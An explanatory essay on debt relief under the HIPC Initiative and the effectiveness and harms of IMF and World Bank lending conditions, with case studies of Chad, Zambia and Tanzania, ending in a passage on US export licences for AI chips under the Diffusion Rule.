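Some countries fell back into debt trouble after completing the scheme. The briefing paper *Debt Sustainability in African HIPCs* finds that, two decades after 2000, the gains had lasted in about half of the African countries in the scheme, while the rest faced renewed risks. A smaller number, at least six of the 37 countries that have completed the scheme, have reached debt distress, in which a government misses payments or has to renegotiate what it owes. Arab News' *Sudan approved for debt relief, $2.5 billion funding by IMF* reports that by June 2021 Ethiopia, Zambia and Chad had applied for relief under the Common Framework, which the G20 group of large economies set up in 2020, and that Mozambique and the Republic of Congo had restructured their debts. Ghana suspended payments on most of its foreign debt in December 2022.

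After the completion point, creditors could no longer threaten to withhold debt relief, but they still had new money to offer. On the day Somalia completed the scheme, the IMF's Board considered a new three-year loan of about $100 million, according to the IMF (2023), and the World Bank had $2.3 billion of projects in the country. Chad was only eight months into a three-year IMF loan when it reached its completion point.

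The IMF still rated Chad at high risk of debt distress later in 2015. By 2018 Chad had another IMF loan, whose conditions included not falling behind on its foreign debts. It fell behind and asked for a waiver, according to the IMF's *Chad* (2018).

The timing suggests that lost leverage was not the main cause, because an oil price shock and borrowing from a new commercial lender had weakened Chad's finances before its creditors gave up anything. Chad's external debt rose from 21% of national income in 2013 to 31% in 2014. Chad had not yet reached the completion point, so the IMF and World Bank could still withhold most of the relief. In 2014 the government bought a 25% stake in the oil consortium operating in the country, largely with money borrowed from the commodity trader Glencore. Chad's oil averaged $98 a barrel that year, and staff expected the price to fall to about $52 in 2015.

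Chad's behaviour in two oil slumps, however, offers some evidence that the prospect of debt relief encourages discipline. In 2008 and 2009, with no working IMF loan programme, the government kept spending and fell behind on its bills. In early 2015, with the IMF and World Bank boards about to vote on its debt relief, it proposed spending cuts worth 6.4% of the non-oil economy. The approaching vote may have contributed, but Chad was also more peaceful by then and had an IMF loan to protect.

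Ethiopia and Ghana reached their completion points in 2004 and Zambia in 2005, more than 15 years before they sought relief again. Every country that completed the scheme lost the same protection against backsliding, yet about half of the African ones kept their gains. The loss of leverage might have made them all somewhat less careful, but it cannot explain why only some got into trouble.

The pandemic better explains the timing, at least for Zambia, which defaulted in November 2020. But the Common Framework opened that same month, so countries may have applied together in early 2021 partly because they could not have applied before. Chad also missed payments in 2018, so some of the trouble began before the pandemic.

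The effect of new lenders is harder to separate from the effect of the IMF's lost leverage. Debt relief made countries look safer to lend to. Ghana and Zambia sold bonds to private investors, and Ethiopia and Zambia borrowed heavily from China. This borrowing added to their debt and also weakened the IMF's remaining conditions, because a government that could borrow elsewhere had less to fear if the IMF withheld a loan. The IMF regained much of its influence only when the money ran out, and Zambia, Ghana and Ethiopia all had to agree to new IMF programmes as part of restructuring their debts.

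## Whether conditions changed what governments did

Long before Zambia defaulted in 2020, lenders had paid it for reforms that mostly did not happen. In the 1980s the World Bank approved four adjustment loans for the country, which support a government's budget in return for policy changes. The loans totaled $212 million, and the Bank paid out more than 98% of the money. Its own evaluation department later rated three of the four as failures because Zambia had not satisfactorily carried out the reforms.

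Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes*, use Zambia to illustrate their general argument that a lender can find governments that already want to reform, but cannot turn an unwilling government into a reformer by adding more conditions and supervision. Testing such a claim requires knowing what governments would have done without the conditions, which is very hard to find out.

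### Domestic politics and the lender's efforts

Dollar and Svensson started with 272 World Bank adjustment loans completed between 1980 and 1995, and had nearly all the data they needed for 182 of them. They judged each programme's success by the ratings of the Bank's evaluation department, which reports to the Board and not to the managers who make the loans. The evaluators asked whether the larger reform had taken place, since a government can meet a long list of minor conditions without changing much. By that standard, 36% of the programmes failed.

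| | Successful programmes (117) | Failed programmes (65) |
|---|---|---|
| Democratically elected government | 50% | 32% |
| Average number of government crises during the reform | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Size of loan | $160 million | $153 million |
| Weeks of staff time spent preparing the loan | 141 | 128 |
| Weeks of staff time spent supervising it | 69 | 101 |

The two groups had almost the same number of conditions, but stable, elected governments succeeded more often, and leaders who had held power for many years succeeded less often. Dollar and Svensson estimate that a recently elected government had a 95% chance of success, compared with about 65% for an authoritarian leader 13 years into his rule. Using political factors alone, they could correctly classify 75% of the programmes, only a modest improvement on the 64% or so that they would have got right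 by predicting success every time.

The failed programmes received almost 50% more supervision than the successful ones, but the Bank put extra staff onto loans that were already in trouble, so this doesn't show that supervision causes failure. To correct for this, Dollar and Svensson used characteristics such as a country's population and region, which affected how much staff time a loan received but, they argue, did not directly affect whether the reform succeeded. They then found no significant relationship between staff time and success.

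However, the correction also made their estimates about three times less precise, so supervision could have had a useful effect that they were unable to detect. They did not apply the correction to the number of conditions, a variable they dropped early because it showed no relationship with success. But if the Bank imposed more conditions on the governments it trusted least, the conditions could have helped even though the two groups looked alike.

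Every loan in the study came with conditions, so the study cannot show what conditional lending achieves compared with no lending or with unconditional lending. Dollar and Svensson acknowledge the first limit. They cite the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who reviewed the major reforms since the Second World War and argued that each had needed both a committed government and foreign money, which helped sustain political support. Since almost every modern reform programme has received aid, they see no systematic way to test his view.

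### Governments that kept coming back

Argentina received 30 adjustment loans from the IMF and the World Bank between 1980 and 1999, and Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana received 26 each, according to Easterly. He thinks this repetition is itself evidence, because a country may need one loan through bad luck, but if it needs a twentieth, the first 19 probably did not fix its problems.

Easterly (2005), in *What did structural adjustment adjust*, found that none of the 20 countries with the most adjustment loans achieved both reasonable growth and control over all the policy problems he measured. About half of recipients had severe economic distortions, regardless of how many loans they had taken. In an earlier version of the paper, Easterly (2002) tried several statistical techniques and could not identify any effect of repeated loans on growth, positive or negative.

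His argument is good evidence that adjustment loans don't usually cure a country's problems, but weaker evidence that they do nothing. Countries with the deepest problems would have kept borrowing even if each loan had helped a little. Similarly, people who go to hospital 20 times are in worse health than people who go once, but some of them would have died without treatment.

Paul Collier's *The Failure of Conditionality* (1997) reports that the World Bank paid Kenya's government four times for the same agricultural reform, and that the government reversed it each time after receiving the money. Collier concluded that aid could not buy reform, and that donors should give it to governments that had already adopted good policies. Tony Killick argued in *Aid and the Political Economy of Policy Change* (1998) that the rewards for reform were usually too small, and punishment too unlikely, to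 outweigh a government's domestic reasons for resisting.

Dreher's 2009 survey of research on IMF conditions found no empirical evidence that conditions strengthen ownership or make a programme more likely to succeed, according to the think tank Chatham House. That finding should shift the burden of proof onto lenders. But researchers have so few unconditional programmes for comparison that they might have struggled to detect either effect even if it existed.

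### How often governments complied

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2007) covers 7,139 structural conditions in 216 programmes that the IMF approved between 1995 and 2004. It counts any condition as structural unless it is a numerical target for the economy, such as a limit on government borrowing. Structural conditions therefore include passing a new tax law or selling a state company. Seventy of the programmes were in countries eligible for the HIPC Initiative. Killick and Dreher, both well-known sceptics, contributed to the evaluation.

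Governments met about 85% of the macroeconomic conditions, but only about half of the structural ones on time. An average programme had 17 structural conditions a year, so a typical government missed the deadline for eight or nine of them.

What followed depended on the kind of condition.

| Kind of structural condition | Share of the total | If the country misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior action | About 30% | The IMF does not approve the loan or complete the review |
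| Performance criterion | About 20% | The IMF cannot pay unless its Board grants a waiver |
| Benchmark | About 50% | Nothing automatic, though IMF management can delay the review |

For half of the conditions, then, missing one did not by itself stop the money.

The evaluators also rated 1,306 conditions by structural depth, meaning how much lasting change each would bring if a government carried it out. Writing a plan or drafting a law had little or no depth. A single change to a controlled price had limited depth, because the government could fail to adjust the price later. Civil service reform had high depth. Fewer than 5% of the conditions had high depth. The Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns for changes at the IMF and World Bank, reports in *IMF conditionality high, effectiveness low* (2008) that governments complied with less than a third of these, compared with 54% of structural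 conditions overall.

Governments therefore complied most with the conditions that required the least of them, so a high compliance rate can mean that the lender asked for very little. Mozambique met most of its debt relief conditions by producing plans, reports and drafts.

The evaluators also found that meeting a condition made little difference to whether governments went on to make further reforms in the same area. According to the Bretton Woods Project, about 40% of the reforms stalled and 5% were reversed, and the results were almost identical whether the government had met the condition on time, met it late or in part, or missed it altogether. IMF staff objected that this was an unfair way to judge conditions. Their objection is reasonable for some conditions, because a law that requires audited accounts may work without any further reform. But the IMF had justified many of the shallow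 conditions as steps toward larger changes, and whether further reforms followed is the right test for those.

In 2009 the IMF abolished structural performance criteria, conditions that stopped payment automatically if they were not met. It now judges progress on structural reforms as part of each regular review. Kincaid (2018), in *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs*, found that compliance was modestly higher in 2010–17 than in 2003–07. Compliance should have fallen if the threat of an automatic stop had been the main reason for it. But by then the IMF was also setting about a third fewer conditions and concentrating on subjects it knew well, so the conditions may have been easier to meet.

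The conditions may also have become somewhat more ambitious. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Structural Conditions, Structural Reforms and Growth* rates 12% of structural conditions as high-depth and 51% as low-depth, though it uses a different sample. IMF conditions still concentrate on budgets, money and banks. According to *How to Gain the Most from Structural Conditionality of IMF-Supported Programs*, they tend not to cover reforms of labour and product markets, and deep-rooted problems have often persisted through IMF programmes as a result.

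### The case that conditions work

The IMF's *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019) is more positive. It examines programmes in progress between September 2011 and the end of 2017, and finds that three-quarters of them achieved at least some success. For most borrowers, success meant solving the foreign payments problem that had led the country to the IMF while supporting growth. For the poorest, it meant significant progress towards a stable economy. Countries that completed their programmes did better than those that abandoned them.

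This is useful evidence that IMF programmes do not usually end in disaster. It is limited evidence that the conditions worked, because IMF staff were grading the IMF's own work and "some success" is an easy standard to meet. Countries that finish a programme also tend to have had stable governments and fewer shocks, which would have helped them anyway. The review attributes falling completion rates partly to weak ownership, and finds that the IMF often expected too much growth from the reforms.

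Outside researchers have become a little more favourable towards IMF programmes. Boston University's *Toward More Effective IMF Programs* summarises 21 recent peer-reviewed studies and the IMF's own research, and reports that the programmes have become better at raising growth. They still do little to change what countries export, and the studies also associate them with higher poverty.

The clearest success is the European Union's requirement that countries carry out reforms before joining. Chatham House says these conditions worked, though it calls this a one-off, and suggests they worked because the milestones were so concrete. The broader economic conditions that the EU attached to its rescue loans in the 2010s had only a marginal effect on the results. The size of the reward probably mattered too. EU membership is permanent, no other organisation offers anything similar, and the candidates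 had asked to join.

The IMF's evaluators reached a related conclusion from case studies of 13 countries, which included interviews with officials and others involved. They found that governments complied when the economic team wanted the reform, and that reforms lasted when the ministry carrying them out wanted them too. Kincaid notes that some officials had asked the IMF for particular conditions to gain leverage over opponents at home. In those cases the condition may well have changed the outcome.

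Ownership is hard to test as an explanation, though, because officials interviewed after a reform has succeeded will probably say that they had always supported it. Pakistan's finance ministry, according to the newspaper Dawn, says that many of the actions in its current IMF programme come from reforms it had already begun. That may be true, but a government would also have reason to say so if the IMF had forced every action. Dollar and Svensson avoid this problem by using facts that a lender can observe in advance, such as whether voters elected the government, but these facts measure commitment only indirectly.

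### Debt relief and its conditions

Countries in the HIPC Initiative received money and conditions together, so a change in their behaviour could be due to either.

Chauvin and Kraay, in *What Has 100 Billion Dollars Worth of Debt Relief Done for Low-Income Countries?* (2005), estimated the present value of the debt relief that 62 countries received between 1989 and 2003. They found little evidence that it had changed how much governments spent or what they spent it on, and no evidence that it had raised growth, investment or the quality of policies. They warned that measurement errors could have hidden an effect. Their data also ended too early to test the HIPC Initiative fairly, since most countries in it had not yet reached the completion point.

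The World Bank's independent evaluation of the initiative, *Debt Relief for the Poorest* (2006), found that among 13 countries past the completion point, the main measure of debt had worsened in 11, and eight were back above the scheme's threshold. These results suggest that the relief often didn't last, but they are little evidence of whether governments carried out the reforms. A country could meet every trigger and still see its debt ratio rise because the price of its exports fell.

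Suppose a country spends more on schools after reaching its decision point. The increase could come from the money freed by interim relief, from a trigger that requires the country to improve its schools, or from both. To tell these causes apart, a researcher would want to compare the country with similar ones that received relief without conditions and others that faced the conditions without relief, but almost none exist. Uganda comes fairly close, because the 2005 initiative cancelled more of its debt without requiring it to repeat the two stages. But it qualified only because it had already completed them, so it is a poor example of a country without conditions.

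The scheme's effects are hard to measure by comparing countries that finished it with those that did not. Sudan has not finished because of a coup and a civil war, so comparing its schools with Mozambique's would mostly measure the effects of war. Comparing the same country before and after its completion point has a similar problem. The revised scheme let countries finish whenever they had carried out the reforms, and they were more likely to do that when they were at peace and the economy was growing. Researchers call this selection, meaning that the same circumstances that put a country into the group receiving relief also affect how well it does afterwards.

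A sharp cut-off can sometimes avoid the selection problem. Countries with debt just above 150% of exports should be much like countries just below it, yet only those above could qualify for relief under that test. However, the original relief near the cut-off was tiny. A country at 151% needed creditors to cancel less than 1% of its debt to reach 150%. The cut-off mattered far more after 2005, because completing the scheme also brought the second round of cancellation. But only 37 countries have completed it, and few can have started close enough to the cut-off to support a comparison.

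Evidence about timing within a single country is more informative. Chad did not meet some of its administrative triggers until 2014, more than 12 years after agreeing to them and shortly before IMF and World Bank staff assessed it. The approaching decision on debt relief is the most plausible reason Chad acted then. But these triggers were reporting requirements, and the conditions had much less visible effect on how well Chad governed.

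### When a threat is believable

A simple model explains much of this pattern. Suppose a lender offers a government $100 million in return for a reform that would cost the government the equivalent of $30 million in money and lost political support. If the government reforms, it ends up $70 million better off. If it doesn't, it gets the full $100 million unless the lender notices and withholds the money.

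Say that the lender has an 80% chance of noticing, and that it withholds the money in half of the cases that it notices. The government then has a 40% chance of losing the $100 million. On average it would gain $60 million by cheating, which is less than the $70 million it would gain by reforming, so it reforms. The general rule is that a government complies if:

cost of reform < benefit × chance of detection × chance of punishment

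With these numbers, the right-hand side is $100 million × 0.8 × 0.5, or $40 million. If the lender punishes only one breach in five, the figure falls to $16 million. The government then gains $84 million on average by cheating, so it drops the reform.

The lender decides whether to punish a breach after it has happened, when punishment may be against its own interests. Suppose that withholding the money would cost the lender $20 million, because the government would stop repaying earlier loans, and would bring it only $5 million in better behaviour from other borrowers. The lender will then grant a waiver. A government that foresees this expects no punishment, so even doubling the loan to $200 million would not persuade it to make reforms it did not already want.

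Lenders often have reasons to keep paying. Dollar and Svensson quote Gus Edgren, a former chief economist of Sweden's aid agency, who described how donors reward staff for how much money they move. An agency that does not spend its budget may receive less the following year, and by the time anyone evaluates the project, most of the people responsible have changed jobs. Lenders also have political reasons. The studies that Boston University reviewed found that countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders are more likely to get loans with easier conditions. An ally can expect more forgiveness than other borrowers, so it has less reason to comply.

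A lender can be more believable if it cares about its reputation. If 40 other borrowers are watching, one waiver may encourage all of them to cheat, which could cost the lender more than the $20 million. This works only if the other borrowers can see what happened and regard the case as similar to their own. They learn less if the lender explains every waiver by a country's special circumstances.

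The debt relief scheme doesn't fit the bleakest version of the model, because the creditors did withhold relief. In early 2002 most of the countries past the decision point were still waiting for full relief, and Chad waited almost 14 years. One likely reason is that delay caused the creditors little trouble. They kept their claims for longer, whereas an aid official who holds back a loan has to explain an unspent budget.

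Delay is also a milder penalty than refusal and is easier for a lender to carry out. If a government values money at 10% less for each year it has to wait, a two-year delay reduces the value of $100 million in relief to $81 million, a loss of $19 million. A lender that always notices when a reform has not been made, and always imposes the delay, can therefore get a reform that costs the government $15 million. If the lender instead threatens to cancel all of the relief but does so only one time in ten, the expected loss is $10 million, and the government will not make the reform.

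The benefit in the formula includes only what the recipient cannot get elsewhere. A government that could borrow $80 million from another lender on similar terms, with no conditions, would risk only $20 million by refusing to reform. Chatham House cites a 2017 study of 54 African countries between 1980 and 2013, which found that each percentage point increase in Chinese aid was associated with 15% fewer World Bank conditions. The World Bank may have asked for less because it knew the borrowers had another option.

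The model's weakest assumption is that governments choose every breach. Somalia failed to harmonise its import duties partly because Puntland's regional government would not cooperate, and threatening a harsher penalty would not have given ministers in Mogadishu control of Puntland's ports. A lender that punishes failures of this kind causes hardship without making the government try harder. But if the lender excuses them all, every government that breaches a condition will claim it was unable to comply.

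### Paying last, or choosing better recipients

With prior actions, the lender waits for the borrower to act instead of having to punish it for failing to. Pakistan had repeatedly delayed two reforms under its IMF loan, until the IMF made both prior actions, so that its Board could not approve the next stage before they were done. Pakistan then completed them, according to Dawn. Because the government and the reforms were the same before and after the change, this is better evidence than most comparisons between countries. But it is only one case, and one of the reforms was publishing a report on governance and corruption, which is much easier than reducing corruption.

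Most prior actions must be steps a government can finish by a certain date, such as passing a law, raising a price or publishing a document. They cannot guarantee that the government will enforce the law for the next ten years. Kenya's four agricultural reforms show this weakness, since the government could satisfy the lender before each payment and reverse the policy afterwards. The recipient also has to trust the lender. If a government raises electricity prices in March and the lender adds another requirement in May, the government will be slower to act next time.

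Selectivity means choosing recipients by what they have already done, instead of paying them for promises. Collier wanted donors to do this, and Dollar and Svensson recommend something close to it. A lender would study a country's politics before lending, support the governments most likely to reform, and use its staff to improve the details of reforms those governments had already decided on. A sincere reformer could still use conditions to commit itself to reform and reassure investors. Conditions currently do this badly, because more than a third of programmes fail and lenders still pay for most of the failures, so an investor learns little when a government signs up for one.

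It is hard to identify reformers beforehand. Dollar and Svensson say their model, applied to the Asian financial crisis of 1997, predicts failure for Indonesia under President Suharto, an authoritarian leader with more than 30 years in power, and success for the newly elected governments of South Korea and Thailand. But they submitted their paper in November 1998, six months after Suharto resigned, so this was not a true forecast.

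Dollar and Svensson's estimates also show that strict selection could rule out many programmes that would have succeeded. If the authoritarian leader 13 years into his rule has a 65% chance of success, a lender that turned away 100 such governments would avoid 35 failures and lose 65 successful programmes. Some of those governments might have reformed without the loan, and the odds would be much worse for a government that was also unstable. Dollar and Svensson do not advise lenders to avoid all risky countries, partly because reform may do the most good there. A rule based on their findings would also count a country's ethnic divisions against it, though its government can do nothing about them.

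Selectivity doesn't remove the lender's temptation to be lenient, either. An agency that is unwilling to stop paying a failing government may be just as unwilling to reject it at the start, especially if the government is an ally or the agency has a budget to spend. The agency can justify accepting the government by describing it as a promising reformer.

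## Conditions that harmed the people they were meant to help

A condition can change what a government does for the worse. Campaigners have blamed debt relief conditions for harm involving the water supply of Tanzania's largest city and the hiring of teachers in Zambia. The original agreements support only part of each claim.

### Water in Dar es Salaam

In 2003 Dar es Salaam had 2.5 million people, but only 98,000 households had a water connection. About 60% of the water leaked away, and the public water authority, DAWASA, billed for only 26%. Most households in poor areas bought water from kiosks, vendors or neighbours at more than three times the normal price. These figures come from Greenhill's *Turning off the taps* (2004), a critical report for the charity ActionAid that draws on interviews with more than 20 officials, companies and campaigners.

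Tanzania accepted a condition about DAWASA in three separate agreements.

| Agreement | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Debt relief, April 2000 | A signed concession with a private company | Tanzania missed it, and creditors granted a waiver |
| World Bank budget loan, July 2000 | Bidding for a concession or lease, up to the choice of an operator | The World Bank recorded full compliance in December 2002 |
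| Loans for water repairs, 2003 | A private operator | City Water took over in August 2003 |

The debt relief trigger in the IMF's *Tanzania* called for a concession, under which a company would take over DAWASA's assets and pay for investment. No company would accept those risks in a system neglected for decades. The Government of Tanzania's *Poverty Reduction Strategy Paper Progress Report 2000/01* (2001) reported that the government had met every other condition but had received no valid bids. The creditors went ahead anyway, and in November 2001 the IMF (2001) announced about $3 billion of relief over time, without mentioning the missed condition.

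City Water's contract was a lease, a weaker arrangement in which the company ran the system and collected the bills while DAWASA owned the pipes and paid for most repairs. The World Bank's *The Dar Es Salaam Water and Sewerage Authority (DAWASA)* dates the offer of debt relief in return for privatisation to 2002. But the relief could no longer be revoked by then, so the creditors could not have used it to obtain the lease.

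The remaining pressure came from new loans. Under the World Bank's *Development Credit Agreement* (2000), an instalment of roughly $40 million depended on bringing DAWASA "to a point of concession/lease". The World Bank, the African Development Bank and the European Investment Bank then offered $143 million for repairs. According to the think tank IISD, Tanzania had to appoint a private operator to receive the money. Greenhill argues that a government with little money and a failing water system could hardly refuse.

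It is harder to establish who first wanted the policy. According to *The experience of Dar es Salaam, Tanzania*, the government decided to privatise DAWASA in 1997 as part of reforms it had agreed with international lenders. That same year, the World Bank planned to lend Tanzania $300 million a year if it sped up privatisation in general and $100 million a year if privatisation stalled. The World Bank's *Tanzania* (1999) contained a plan for a ten-year lease a year before the debt relief trigger. The decision was formally Tanzania's, but nobody can know what the government would have chosen if $200 million a year in loans had not depended on privatisation.

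Only one bidder remained for the lease, a British and German joint venture that set up City Water with a Tanzanian partner. The venture never fully met the qualification criteria, but the World Bank did not object. City Water installed only 2,500 of the 170,000 meters its contract required, and by March 2005 it had lost about $12.3 million. DAWASA gave notice ending the contract that May, and the government deported the company's foreign managers. One international tribunal later found that Tanzania had violated a treaty but awarded no damages, while another awarded DAWASA about $3.8 million.

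Greenhill reported in 2004 that water bills had risen substantially but quality had not improved, and that City Water was cutting off whole areas because a few households had not paid. ActionAid opposed the policy and did its research less than a year into the lease. But the World Bank's *Tanzania* also rates the water project's results and the Bank's own performance as moderately unsatisfactory. The public company that replaced City Water faced the same problems and improved only gradually over five years. The lease therefore probably led to higher bills and two years of delay, but it did not ruin a service that had been working.

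In its later account, the World Bank blamed the lack of competition, poor allocation of risk, the operator's failure to check what it was taking on, weak laws and poor communication. It did not include its own lending conditions, which belong on the list because a government that needs a private operator to get its loan is in a weak position to reject the only bidder.

### Teachers in Zambia

Zambia reached its decision point in December 2000 and expected to reach the completion point three years later. In February 2004, with debt relief already late, the government announced that it could not employ about 9,000 newly trained teachers, according to IRIN's *Government Finances Leave 9,000 Teachers Stranded* (2004). The Global Campaign for Education's *Undervaluing teachers* (2004) blamed the lenders, arguing that to qualify for debt relief, Zambia had been "forced to stop hiring the teachers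 and health workers it desperately needs".

Zambia's limit on public wages, 8% of national income, was part of its IMF loan programme and was not among the debt relief triggers listed in the IMF and IDA's *Enhanced Initiative for Heavily Indebted Poor Countries Completion Point Document* (2005). However, one trigger was satisfactory performance under an IMF programme, so breaking the limit could still delay debt relief. Other triggers encouraged higher spending on wages. Zambia had to raise education's share of the budget it controlled from 18.5% to at least 20.5%, and pay new rural teachers enough to keep a household above the poverty line.

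In April 2003 Zambia's government raised public pay and introduced a housing allowance. Dawson (2004), then the IMF's director of external relations, wrote in *A Response to the Global Campaign for Education* that paying these in full would have put the wage bill over its limit by 2.5% of national income. Zambia lost its IMF loan programme and had to rebuild its record under a staff-monitored programme.

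The monitored programme then also went off track, but not because of wages. In the Government of Zambia's *Letter of Intent* (2004), the finance minister reported that the wage bill had met its target while the government overspent on fertiliser subsidies, travel, by-elections and payments to mine workers. The pay dispute therefore explains how the delay began but not why it lasted until 2005.

Zambia and the IMF both helped set the wage limit. Zambia's 2003 budget allocated 8% of national income to wages, and the Government of Zambia's *Letter of Intent, Memorandum of Economic and Financial Policies* (2004) describes the limit as government policy. The letter is weak evidence of ownership, since governments write these letters to obtain the IMF's approval. According to the IMF's *Public Information Notice*, its directors urged Zambia to keep to 8% so that it could spend more on its priorities.

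Dawson denied that the IMF had ever prohibited Zambia from hiring teachers. Its programme had included a hiring freeze in 2002 but had explicitly exempted teachers, doctors and nurses. He blamed the pay rises and a backlog of retirements. More than 7,000 teachers were ready to retire but remained on the payroll, without working, because the government could not afford their retirement benefits. The Netherlands gave about $10 million to clear the backlog. Zambia's education ministry also denied that the lenders' conditions were to blame, and said it had no money for salaries.

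Dawson was right about the formal rules, but a limit on total pay can stop hiring even if it doesn't ban it. Suppose a government is allowed to spend $100 million on wages and employs 50,000 people at $2,000 each. If it raises pay by 10%, it can afford only about 45,500 people. Leaving posts empty will probably be easier than dismissing 4,500 workers, so newly trained teachers are not hired.

Hiring 7,000 more teachers at the September 2004 minimum salary for trained teachers would have cost about 66 billion kwacha a year, or roughly $13 million (0.3% of national income). The 2003 pay awards would have exceeded the wage limit by about eight times that amount. Zambia's wage bill came to 7.8% of national income in 2004, which suggests that the country could have hired some of the teachers without breaking the limit. The claim that the IMF forced Zambia to stop hiring is therefore overstated.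 But the IMF could have exempted new teachers from the wage limit at very little cost, as it had exempted them from the hiring freeze.

Pupils were among those harmed. Zambia had abolished primary school fees in 2002, and enrolment rose by 15% between 2001 and 2003, but the number of teachers did not keep up and classes grew. The 2005 budget finally provided for 7,000 more teachers.

When Zambia was considered for full relief in 2005, IMF and World Bank staff recommended waivers for three missed triggers, including the privatisation of the electricity company and the sale of a state bank. The lenders were prepared to give way on privatisation in both Tanzania and Zambia. They were much less flexible about the IMF programme, even though its wage limit could work against the education triggers.

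### Evidence from many countries

Several sociologists have tried to measure whether IMF conditions do harm more generally. Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King (2016), in *IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014*, collected 55,465 conditions from loans to 131 countries. They tested the IMF's claim that it had given governments more freedom to choose their own policies, and found little evidence of a fundamental change. After 2008, the number of conditions rose again and the IMF brought back many reforms that it said it no longer demanded.

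Stubbs, Kentikelenis and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of IMF conditionality on government health expenditure*, studied 16 West African countries between 1995 and 2014. They estimate that each additional binding condition reduced government health spending per person by 0.248% (95% confidence interval 0.060% to 0.435%). At that rate, 25 conditions would lower health spending by about 6%. They explain that the conditions leave governments with less money to invest in health, lead them to hire fewer doctors and nurses, and make it harder for them to spend the health budgets they have.

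*The World System and the Hollowing Out of State Capacity* (Reinsberg, Kentikelenis and colleagues, 2019) covers up to 141 developing countries between 1985 and 2014 and finds that structural conditions worsened the quality of government administration.

The main objection to this research is again the selection problem, because countries in crisis both borrow and suffer. A country whose exports collapse will probably cut health spending and also have to accept more IMF conditions, so the two would occur together even if the conditions had no effect.

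The West African study partly addresses this problem by comparing each country with itself over time and adjusting for the circumstances that lead countries to borrow. The comparison removes permanent differences between countries, such as a long history of poor government, but it handles sudden crises less well because they are changes over time. The study of administration relies on the IMF's finances, which affect how many conditions it imposes for reasons that have little to do with any one borrower. This approach is better but could still mislead if the years when the IMF was short of money were also unusually bad for the countries that normally receive the most conditions.

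The lenders point to rising social spending. The IMF (2003) reported that the 27 countries then receiving debt relief were spending almost four times as much on social services as on debt payments. Before the scheme, they had spent slightly more on debt than on health and education combined. Much of the change came from lower debt payments, which were expected to fall by more than half relative to government revenue, enough to roughly double the ratio of social spending to debt payments. The rest of the change suggests that social spending also rose, although the later figure covers more services than the earlier one. Debt relief could have raised health spending even if the conditions attached to it limited the increase, so the IMF's figures don't refute the West African study.

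### How conditions cause harm

Lenders can ask for too much at once. The proposed triggers for Tanzania contained 28 separate actions, from vaccinating children to opening the stock market to foreigners. The World Bank's loan that year added 24 numbered conditions, some of them overlapping. The same few capable officials had to carry out these reforms and document them for the lenders, which may be one reason structural conditions weaken administration.

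A lender may also set conditions on matters it does not understand or control. In Zambia the IMF led on the wage bill and the World Bank led on schools, so neither was clearly responsible for ensuring the wage limit left room for enough teachers. The World Bank knew far more about water projects, but the trigger in Dar es Salaam depended on private companies that neither the Bank nor the government could compel to sign.

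Targets can displace the aims behind them. Residents of Dar es Salaam needed more and cleaner water, but lenders can check a contract more easily than the flow from thousands of taps. The World Bank's 2000 agreement defined bringing a service to the point of concession as a series of bidding steps that ended with choosing an operator "(if any)". Tanzania could apparently have met that definition by completing the bidding without choosing an operator.

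People harmed by a bad decision often had no say in it. Greenhill found that even Tanzania's members of parliament knew little about the water lease. At least $1.3 million of a World Bank loan, which Tanzanians had to repay, went to the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, for a campaign to promote privatisation to them. The World Bank had much less at stake, because Tanzania owed it the money whether or not the lease worked.

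Delay also costs the borrower money, even when the lender has good grounds for it. The Bretton Woods Project's *Life under the IMF's magnifying glass* (2004) estimated that Zambia would have to pay close to $300 million in debt service in 2004 if it failed to reach the completion point. The immediate loss was smaller because new IMF loans covered nearly all of what Zambia owed the IMF that year, and the IMF had delivered 75% of its promised relief by March 2005. But Zambia would have to repay the new loans too. Jubilee USA's *Understanding the Heavily Indebted Poor Country Initiative (HIPC)* counts at least nine cases in which the IMF suspended interim relief because a country's programme had gone off track. Schools and clinics can then lose money because a finance ministry overspent on something else.

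## US export licences for AI chips: compute with conditions attached

The United States already withholds computing power from foreign buyers that do not meet its conditions. It does this mainly through export licences, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues to companies that want to send sensitive goods abroad. The conditions have changed repeatedly since January 2025, and BIS never enforced the version that most resembled debt relief.

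### How a licence works

An export licence is permission for a particular sale. The seller applies for it and describes the chips, the buyer and the intended use. Officials from Commerce and other departments then decide whether to approve the sale. A seller that ships without a required licence breaks the law. American courts often cannot reach the buyer, so the United States' main leverage over the buyer is the threat of cutting off further chips.

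Whether a sale needs a licence depends on how powerful the chips are, where they are going, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with them. For example, sellers need a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, just as they do to supply its head office in Beijing. This requirement dates from November 2023, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

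BIS also announces how it will treat applications. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses nearly all of them, while under case-by-case review, officials weigh each one. A licence exception lets the seller ship without applying if the sale meets certain terms.

The rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. An order of 1,000 H100s has a TPP of about 15.8 million.

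### The Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration published BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which extended licensing of advanced chips to the whole world. One purpose was to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors. The other, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, was to give the best American models and large clusters of chips to countries and companies willing to accept safety and security measures. The rule sorted countries into three groups.

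| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | No overall limit for companies based there |
| Most other countries | India, Israel, Poland, the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027, with more for approved buyers |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Iran, Russia | Presumption of denial |

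Before their first delivery, buyers in the allied countries had to sign a certificate that also covered all later shipments. They promised not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group without permission, and not to rent them to such companies for training the most powerful models.

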